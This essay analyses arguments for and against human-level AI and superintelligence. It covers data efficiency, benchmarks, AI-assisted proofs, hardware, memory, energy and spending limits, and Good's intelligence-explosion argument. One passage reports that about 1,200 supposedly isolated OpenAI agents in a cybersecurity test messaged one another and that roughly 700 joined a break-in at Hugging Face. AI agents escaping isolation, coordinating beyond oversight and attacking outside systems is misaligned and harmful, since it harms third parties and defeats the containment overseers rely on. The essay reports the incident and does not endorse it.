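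*The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI implies for cognitive science, accepts this difference and adds that AI models use learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart and fail in ways that people don't. It still defends using AI as a model of human learning, because nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn. For the argument from capacity, the difference in data suggests that a machine with the brain's FLOP/s may still learn much less from each example than a person does. This matters most for skills that few people have written about, because developers can't make up for it by collecting more text.

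Part of the gap comes from how much the models learn. No teenager knows medicine, tax law and dozens of languages, so some of those 12 trillion words supply knowledge that no single person has. Learning language itself seems to take far fewer words. In the 2023 BabyLM competition, teams trained models on 100 million words or fewer. On the contest's tests of grammar and comprehension, the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words.

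Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, compares bytes instead of words. He assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

LeCun calculates that a child takes in roughly as much data through the eyes as the text used to train the largest language models contains. He concludes that text alone will never be enough and that machines must learn from something like video. His calculation also implies that children are less efficient learners than they seem. But children born blind learn to talk and reason without this visual data, so vision can't be essential to those abilities. Most of the visual signal is also redundant. Zheng and Meister's kittens, which grew up seeing only vertical stripes, learned about two bits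 from all that input.

Doubts about how much data machines need to learn were once mainly about games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) challenged researchers to build systems that learn tasks such as the video game Frostbite from as little data as people need. The leading program of the time had played each game for about 924 hours, while the people it was compared with had two hours of practice. The challenge was still unmet when Cotra wrote her 2020 report.

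ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, measures something close to this. It puts a model into unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% at release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

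On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for every company's models and treats the resulting 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. That score is a legitimate measure of whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar games, since people also get to use their memories. The jump from 62.7% suggests that Astra's main difficulty was keeping track of what it had already found out.

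These results badly weaken the claim that AI can't learn something new from a little experience. They don't affect the comparison of word counts, because Astra had already had an enormous amount of training before its first game. People also come to a new game with years of experience, but that experience includes far less text.

### Always the first day at the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. It can learn during a task from the text and results it is given, but what it learns is lost when the task ends unless it is saved. Bostrom told Business Insider that using current AI is like having a brilliant new recruit, except that it is "always their first day at the job" (quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). Developers could keep training a model on each user's work, but new training tends to damage what the model learned earlier,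 for much the same reason that memories interfere with each other in a brain.

This limits what METR's time horizons can show. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

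METR bases its task times on skilled people, but most of them, like the model, are new to the project they are working on. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to solve some real problems in software that the staff maintained. If that ratio held generally, a task at the 16-hour horizon would take someone who knew the project between one and three hours. The growth in the horizon would be just as real, but a model that could do such a task might replace only those few hours of an experienced employee's work.

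Some practical evidence supports Bostrom. According to The Week, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, uses the term "Klarna Effect" for employers boasting about replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehiring people. Written notes and retraining every few months help make up for a model's inability to learn on the job, but they suit general skills better than knowledge of one company's customers or habits. The gap therefore remains, and we can't tell from time horizons or mathematical results how long it will last.

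### More than one ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, reject the question of whether people or machines are more intelligent. The Week quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, and they think its fluent language tempts people to imagine a mind catching up with ours. An essay in Persuasion likewise calls intelligence a subjective judgment, like beauty, that covers many separate abilities. It cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who in 1983 proposed distinct intelligences, including linguistic, spatial and musical ones. It adds that passing a bar exam, which is largely a test of recall, doesn't make a machine a competent lawyer.

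Son's phrase "10,000 times smarter" assumes a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't, because we can check it one domain at a time, using as many separate scales as Riemer and Peter want. The uneven results do mean that there may never be a moment when AI is at "human level". It could be far better than people at mathematics for years before it can clear a table.

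The bar exam is a bad test of an AI's legal ability. A better test would be to give an AI and a group of lawyers the same real cases and have other lawyers assess the results without knowing which were the AI's.

A February 2026 essay in The Conversation argues that human intelligence is embodied and collective. Children learn through touch, movement and shared attention, and their abstract reasoning later builds on this experience, while language models only learn statistical patterns in text. It also argues that even the greatest scientists depend on a shared language, institutions and earlier generations, so comparing an AI with one person leaves out most of what makes people intelligent.

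Language models have done best at mathematics and programming, and much worse at controlling robots. If abstract reasoning needed a body, they should have done worst at the most abstract subjects. The argument from embodiment is therefore plausible for physical work, but it implies a weakness in abstract subjects that the models haven't shown. They may not truly understand the mathematics, but that objection is about understanding and gives no reason to expect them to fail.

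The collective argument partly favours AI, because models learn from what the collective wrote down. The essay claims that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate, but by the summer that was a poor description. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Riemer and Peter see the incident as a gross security failure at OpenAI, not as an emerging superintelligence. They may well be right, but the agents did cooperate.

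The essay's better point is that the models mostly have the knowledge of people who write in a few languages. About 80% of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. A benchmark in English or mathematical notation would not show what a model lacks as a result.

### LeCun and Mitchell on language models

LeCun believes machines can become as intelligent as people, but he doubts that language models will. In March 2025 he told the Big Technology podcast that scaling them up would not produce human-level AI. He expected users to feel as if they had someone with a PhD beside them, but said they would actually have a system with a gigantic memory that could not invent solutions to new problems. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French business magazine Alliancy. He favours "world models",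 which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings and use the predictions to plan.

One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, and the errors are independent, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. These figures assume that the model can't recover from a mistake, which would make long chains of reasoning almost impossible. But models can often notice a mistake and go back, so a longer answer also gives them more chances to fix their errors.

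Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more concerned with what test scores mean. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave AI models and people simple puzzles in which a few coloured grids illustrate a rule, such as "keep the largest object", and asked for both the answer and the rule. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy, but the rules they stated relied on superficial features of the grids much more often than people's did. When the puzzles were presented as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although some models described the right rule and then failed to apply it.

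So a score can overstate or understate a model's ability. Mitchell wants AI researchers to use the kind of controls that psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't explain what they are doing. ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of her concern, because a shortcut that works on one grid is unlikely to get a model through a series of unfamiliar games. But it scores only what the model does, so it can't show whether the model grasped the rule the way a person would.

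### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a good test of LeCun's claim about new problems, because nobody can retrieve a proof that doesn't exist yet. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem set, consists of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The test changed somewhat between the two scores, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath set, but errors on that scale can't account for a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

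Unlike the problems in FrontierMath, those in the results that followed had no known answers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. Many people find the result credible, but it had received no formal recognition by late November. It is also weak evidence of invention, because Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route they were following. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research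 that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that the others could contain errors. The results included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

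The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have a real part of exactly 1/2. In August 2026 Anthropic described how a research version of Claude had tried to solve it and failed. Claude did prove that at least 67.2% of these zeros have that real part; the previous best was 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution, and Anthropic did not expect Claude's methods to lead to one.

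On 20 November Alpöge published a proof that he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced a day later that the proof was correct, after four checks:

1. The hypothesis was stated correctly. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and specialists had already vetted it.
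2. The code compiled without errors for dozens of people.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and not an easier one that resembled it.
4. Several independent programs accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every function that mathematicians would like to include. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance, so this is no sign of doubt about the proof.

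The result came much sooner than expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might solve the problem together by 2050.

It is less clear how much of the work Claude did, though it did more than look things up. Alpöge, who had won a prize for America's best young mathematicians, said that he steered the research towards a promising approach, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In his note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Their collaboration produced over 250,000 pages.

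It is also unclear whether Claude came up with new ideas or combined old ones. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had toyed with but never put together, while the new proof seems at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the new proof, says mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is. They value what they call theory building, the concepts that explain why a theorem is true, and may need months or years to find out whether this proof contains any.

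LeCun's description of a system that can't invent solutions to new problems no longer fits, even if the proof turns out to contain only old ideas. Combining known techniques to prove something that no one had managed to prove for 167 years is a way of solving a new problem, and most human mathematicians work like that too. His formula for compounding errors also predicts poorly here. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the proof would have had about a 1 in 24 million chance of being right. But Lean rejects invalid steps, so an AI system can find its mistakes and try again.

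LeCun could reasonably answer that a language model with a proof checker and an expert guide is more than a language model. The Conversation's essay warns that models trained on AI-generated data will amplify their own errors, but in mathematics a developer can use the checker to discard every proof that fails. No checker exists for running a company or raising a child. We can therefore infer little from the proofs about LeCun's doubts concerning the physical world, or about any work where it takes years to find out whether a decision was right. Nor can we infer anything about brain-equivalent hardware, since Alpöge's announcement didn't even specify which version of Claude he used.

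### Is human-like learning intractable?

The most ambitious objection is meant to apply to any future system that learns from data, however much hardware it has. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that building human-like AI by learning from examples is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it.

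They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She can sometimes fail, as long as her probability of success meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and state in their "Ingenia Theorem" that it is intractable.

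The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast learning method would also give a fast solution to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists believe has none. In that problem, you are given examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must determine whether some short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test whether the program it produced beat chance, which would settle which case was true. So if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, as believed, her method can't exist.

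Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that D means two different things in this proof. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of AI-by-Learning, but in the reduction it has to stand for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance could come from any of them. A method might learn human behaviour and still fail on those examples. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

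He shows the problem with the proof by applying it to another task. The mathematics doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so the same proof would show that a computer can't learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, into categories. Neural networks have done that since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone playing chess makes legal moves, and someone writing English mostly produces grammatical sentences. A learning method can exploit this structure if it has suitable inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. The first networks to do well on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn despite its structure.

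Another possible repair is to find some human behaviour that can't be learned. People can follow complicated procedures, and a few of these, such as encryption with a secret key, produce outputs that no one can predict from examples. But people usually carry them out on paper or with a computer, and if the training data includes the intermediate steps or the program, learning may become much easier. If the data leaves out the secret key, the task is impossible, but this is uninteresting because a person without the key couldn't do it either.

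Existing language models also make the theorem hard to believe as a claim about people. Predicting the next word in a text is one form of learning human behaviour from examples, and the models beat chance at it by a huge margin after a feasible amount of training. Text is only a small part of what people do, but to defend the theorem on that ground, van Rooij and colleagues would need to show which of the other parts is intractable, and their proof doesn't distinguish between them. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown the opposite, and he agrees with them that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

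## Can memory and computing power keep growing?

Forecasts based on capacity assume that computing power will keep growing for years, but some engineers doubt that it can. One is Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, who is known for methods that fit large models onto small machines. In 2015 he estimated that a brain does about 10^21 FLOP/s. In December 2025 he published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), in which he complained that people who forecast superintelligence treat computing as abstract, when it is a physical process that takes up space and has to move information around.

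### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Numbers must be moved to a processor before it can work on them, and this can take far more energy than the arithmetic itself. In measurements published in 2014 by Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, multiplying two 32-bit numbers on chips of that time took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one such number from main memory took about 640. Smaller transistors have since greatly reduced the energy needed for arithmetic, but they help less with moving data.

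Memory also gets slower as it gets bigger. A memory 100 times as large takes up 100 times the area, so its wires are about ten times as long. The delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because a longer wire has more resistance and also needs more charge. A wire ten times as long can therefore have 100 times the delay, although engineers can reduce this by amplifying the signal along the way, which uses more energy. Dettmers gives the example of caches, the small memories built into a processor. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one, but they are slower because they are farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic.

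Nvidia's GB300 chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and it can read 8 × 10^12 bytes a second from the memory beside it:

2.5 × 10^15 / (8 × 10^12) ≈ 310 operations per byte.

If a program does fewer than 310 operations with each byte it fetches, part of the chip sits idle. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10^19 FLOP/s, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He also thinks the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, already handles the trade-off between computing and fetching data about as well as physics allows. This is a much stronger claim than the one about wires, and he gives no calculation for it.

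### "Maybe one, maybe two more years"

Dettmers also argues that, as a general rule, linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. He thinks chips used to improve fast enough to provide that growth, so developers could make steady progress with roughly steady increases in spending. In his view, performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each help only once, such as special circuits for AI arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor), and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements in how chips are connected to run out in 2026 or 2027, and said scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years", the first of which has now passed.

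Number formats are his best example. Each halving from 16 bits to 8 to 4 can roughly double a chip's speed, but only two more halvings are possible before numbers reach a single bit. The step from 8 bits to 4 still helped a good deal, if the vendor's own figures are right. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that 4-bit training is 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit training, and that running a model is up to three times as fast.

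Prices don't support a peak in 2018. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. The flat period fits Dettmers's account better. In early 2023, by Epoch AI's quarterly figures, a dollar spent on H100s bought only 27% more performance than a dollar spent on A100s, the previous generation. But Blackwell's gain didn't depend on less precise numbers, since a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100 at both 16 and 8 bits.

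Dettmers could answer that Blackwell was already on sale when he wrote, and that he was predicting what would come next. By Nvidia's announced figures, Blackwell's successor, Rubin, does more than three times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a GB200, but whether that improves performance per dollar depends on the price. The claim of a peak in 2018 is also hard to test if every later improvement counts as a one-off, since long trends in computing have usually consisted of separate inventions, each of which eventually stopped producing gains.

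Even if chips had stopped improving, scaling would slow less than he suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Developers' costs were therefore already rising exponentially, and most of the growth in computation came from higher spending. If chips stayed at today's performance per dollar and spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, computation would grow 150-fold in four years instead of 625-fold. Reaching 625-fold would take about 14 months longer.

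Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch AI reported no slowdown in November 2026. Dettmers's rule implies a fixed number of points for each multiplication of computing, so it may be correct, but it doesn't give a date for progress to stop. Whether the rule holds also depends on the scale used to measure progress. METR's time horizons went from under four minutes to 16 hours or more in about three years, which is exponential progress for exponential resources.

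Dettmers's argument that AGI will never arrive depends partly on a demanding definition, which requires AGI to do physical work as well as intellectual work. He expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world is so expensive to collect. He may be right, but an AI that did all the intellectual work and no physical work would still be what most of the forecasters have in mind.

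### Fu's reply: the chips are mostly idle

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at the computing company Together AI, replied a week later with an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". He accepted that the constraints are real but thought AI was nowhere near them. By his figures, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and running finished models often uses less than 10%.

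In *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes calculated 37% for the same training run. The two figures are probably percentages of different peak speeds. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Its chips handle these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so 37% of the 16-bit peak is about 18% of the 8-bit peak.

If training uses 20% of the chips' capacity, perfect use would multiply training computation by five, or about one year's growth at the recent rate. Nobody gets close to perfect use, and doubling it to 40% would equal about five months' growth. Fu is right that there is headroom, but using it would also be a one-off gain.

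There is more to gain in running models, though the chips are idle there largely for the reason Dettmers describes. A GB300 can read the 200 gigabytes of a 100-billion-parameter model 40 times a second, so a single user gets 40 pieces of text a second. This uses 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of what the chip can do. With 100 users at once, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, which raises the figure to 32%. But it also has to store every user's conversation, and the model leaves less than one gigabyte of memory for each. Good software can therefore recover much of the idle capacity until the memory is full.

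Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 therefore came from something else, perhaps faster memory or better software. This supports Fu, because such gains were expected to be running out by then, although Dettmers allowed that they might last until 2027.

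Fu also argued that released models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips. At the end of 2025, clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips had hardly affected any model that people could use. The models of 2026 were much better, as he would have expected, but their developers haven't published enough to show how much of the improvement came from newer chips.

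Dettmers and Fu disagree less about what AI can already do. According to the notes for their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu thinks AI agents can now help write kernels, the very demanding programs that control how a chip does its arithmetic. Dettmers argued the same month that agents should write more than 90% of all code and text.

### Twenty watts and a gigawatt

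Dettmers uses the brain as evidence that intelligence has physical limits. He says a primate's food intake predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy. He argues that human brains can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't absorb enough food to supply two larger brains, her own and her baby's. He thinks digital computers are close to a similar limit.

But a brain uses about 20 watts because the body can spare little more of the energy it gets from food, while a data centre can take its power from the grid. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now estimates to have the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, uses about a gigawatt, as much as 50 million brains.

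| System | Power | Operations a second | Energy per operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, at Carlsmith's median | 20 watts | 10^15 | 0.02 picojoules |
| One H100 | 700 watts | 10^15 | 0.7 picojoules |
| Colossus 2 | About 1 gigawatt | 1.5 × 10^21 | 0.7 picojoules |
| Brain, at 10^21 FLOP/s | 20 watts | 10^21 | 0.00000002 picojoules |

Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's computing power implies that the brain is about 35 times as energy-efficient as an H100 chip. If the brain instead performed 10^21 FLOP/s, it would be 35 million times as efficient, and each operation would use no more than seven times the minimum energy that the laws of physics require for erasing a single bit.

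Although an H100 is 35 times less efficient than the brain, it costs little to power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 7 cents an hour, while the hardware costs nearly a dollar an hour if it lasts four years. If the chip needed ten times as much power, the electricity would cost 70 cents an hour and the chip could still run the same programs. At the highest estimate of the brain's computing power, matching one brain would take 700 megawatts, or $70,000 of electricity an hour. That is far too expensive for doing an accountant's work, but sites with that much power already exist, so the power requirement wouldn't prevent someone from building the machine.

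Training a model also takes far more energy than a brain uses, but a company can spread that energy over many copies of the model. Training for a month at a one-gigawatt site takes 720 million kilowatt-hours, while a brain uses about 5,600 in its first 32 years. If the company makes a million copies, the training energy is 720 kilowatt-hours per copy, about an eighth of what the brain used.

Cost can still limit ability indirectly, because nobody will develop an ability if the training run it requires is unaffordable. How far the supply of memory and computing power can grow therefore matters more than efficiency does.

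### Shortages that delay growth

In late 2026 the most obvious shortage is in memory chips. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest maker and a supplier to Nvidia, expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production. TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027 and continue* (2026) reports that in July the company expected the shortage to be worst in 2027. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

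These companies benefit when customers expect a shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Some investors fear that record spending will instead end in oversupply, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026), and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. The memory business has a long history of shortages followed by gluts. The current shortage is already causing investment that should eventually end it. SK Hynix is spending at least $30 billion on new capacity this year, up from about $23 billion in 2025.

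Memory supply could still slow AI down for several years. High-bandwidth memory is a type of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and competes with the other types for the same factories. Engadget reports that it makes up about 20% of DRAM production in 2026 and could reach almost 40% by 2029. That shift alone would roughly double the supply for AI chips. But sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate would grow nearly 16-fold over the same three years. To keep the same amount of memory for each unit of computing, total DRAM production would also have to grow about eightfold. More likely, either AI chips will have less memory relative to their speed, continuing the trend that upset Moravec's forecast, or their sales will grow more slowly.

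Electric power also takes time to supply. AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The most power used by a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued until the end of 2030, the largest site would need about 28 gigawatts, comparable to what all AI uses now. Developers would probably spread training over several sites before then.

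Larger sites also tend to take longer to build, so Epoch AI argued in an earlier analysis that the growth of computing power would slow, citing Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, then expected in late 2029 or 2030. Build times have delayed growth less than Epoch AI expected. It now expects Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and says a company can build a gigawatt site in about two years.

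### What could end it

Money is a harder limit. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If that spending tripled every year until 2030, it would reach $4 trillion, more than 3% of what the world now produces in a year. Investors might accept that if AI had already made the economy much larger, but otherwise spending has to stop tripling within a few years. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares had already fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

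If spending levelled off, computing would still grow as chips improved. At 49% a year, a tenfold increase would take almost six years, compared with 17 months when computing grows fivefold each year. Growth would more or less end only if Dettmers were also right about chips, and even then the machines already built would remain in use.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined power, chip production, data and the delays in sending signals between chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, again found that growth would probably continue until then, and named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. In November 2026 Epoch AI still expected its trends to continue through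 2030. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2030, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would match one of about 10^34 FLOP using 2020 methods. That is between Cotra's short-horizon requirement of 10^31 FLOP and her long-horizon requirement of 10^38.

More computing may also buy less and less. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation. As a formula,

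error ∝ computation^(−0.05).

At fivefold growth a year, a millionfold increase takes almost nine years. Toby Ord, in forum comments collected as *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, expected growth to slow a little in 2026 and appreciably from 2027. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ord thought developers could increase the computation used for this about tenfold before it matched the initial training on text, and then perhaps tenfold again. After that, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power.

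Growth in spending and chip supply for 2027 doesn't appear to be slowing much. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to have at least ten gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. But Ord doubts how much this computing will achieve, and his date is still a month away. The capability index shows no sign of the small slowdown he expected in 2026, which counts slightly against him. He had a reason to discount such scores, though, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and these abilities are also the easiest to test. Progress in other kinds of work could already be slower than the index suggests.

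## Would human-level AI soon lead to superintelligence?

Even if computing power keeps growing and somebody eventually uses it to build human-level AI, the argument from capacity still depends on its fifth step, that this AI would soon become superintelligence. Defenders of this step rarely mention the brain. They reason that an AI as good as people at all intellectual work would be as good at AI research, so it could help build its own successor.

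### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published the classic version of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

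Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because he didn't account for how long each improvement would take. If improvements get harder to find, a cleverer designer might still need longer to find the next one. Good also needed to assume that better AI speeds up research by more than the research gets harder.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of AI research, but that the next doubling takes k times as much work. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, n doublings take

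1 + k/2 + (k/2)^2 + … + (k/2)^(n−1) years.

Ten doublings take 3.8 years if k is 1.5, ten years if k is 2, and 113 years if k is 3. With k at 1.5, even an endless series of doublings would take only four years in total. Machines design better machines in all three cases, but an intelligence explosion occurs only if k is below 2.

The value of k is unknown for real research, and ability has no natural unit to double. Economists can still study the question by using a measurable substitute, such as the computation needed to reach a given result. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a model of whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself. A model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought gives roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would make three years of progress in one year.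 It assumes that returns fall as software approaches its limits, which amounts to k rising over time, so progress could speed up enormously for a while and still slow down later.

Good's argument also started with a machine that surpassed everyone. An AI that only matched a skilled researcher would add one researcher to the many thousands already working, unless its owner could run many copies.

### Running more copies

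After training a model, a developer can use the same computers to run many copies of it. A computer that could train GPT-3 in a month could then run about 100,000 copies of it at human reading speed. If the ratio were similar for a human-level AI researcher, its developer could add 100,000 researchers as soon as training ended. Copies can run around the clock, and each has all the original's knowledge from the start. They can also be fast, since one GB300 chip can run a model with 100 billion parameters at more than ten times human reading speed.

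Once human-level AI exists, hardware figures are much more informative than they are in a comparison with the brain, because the amount of hardware determines how much of the AI's ability its owner can use. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without affecting this.

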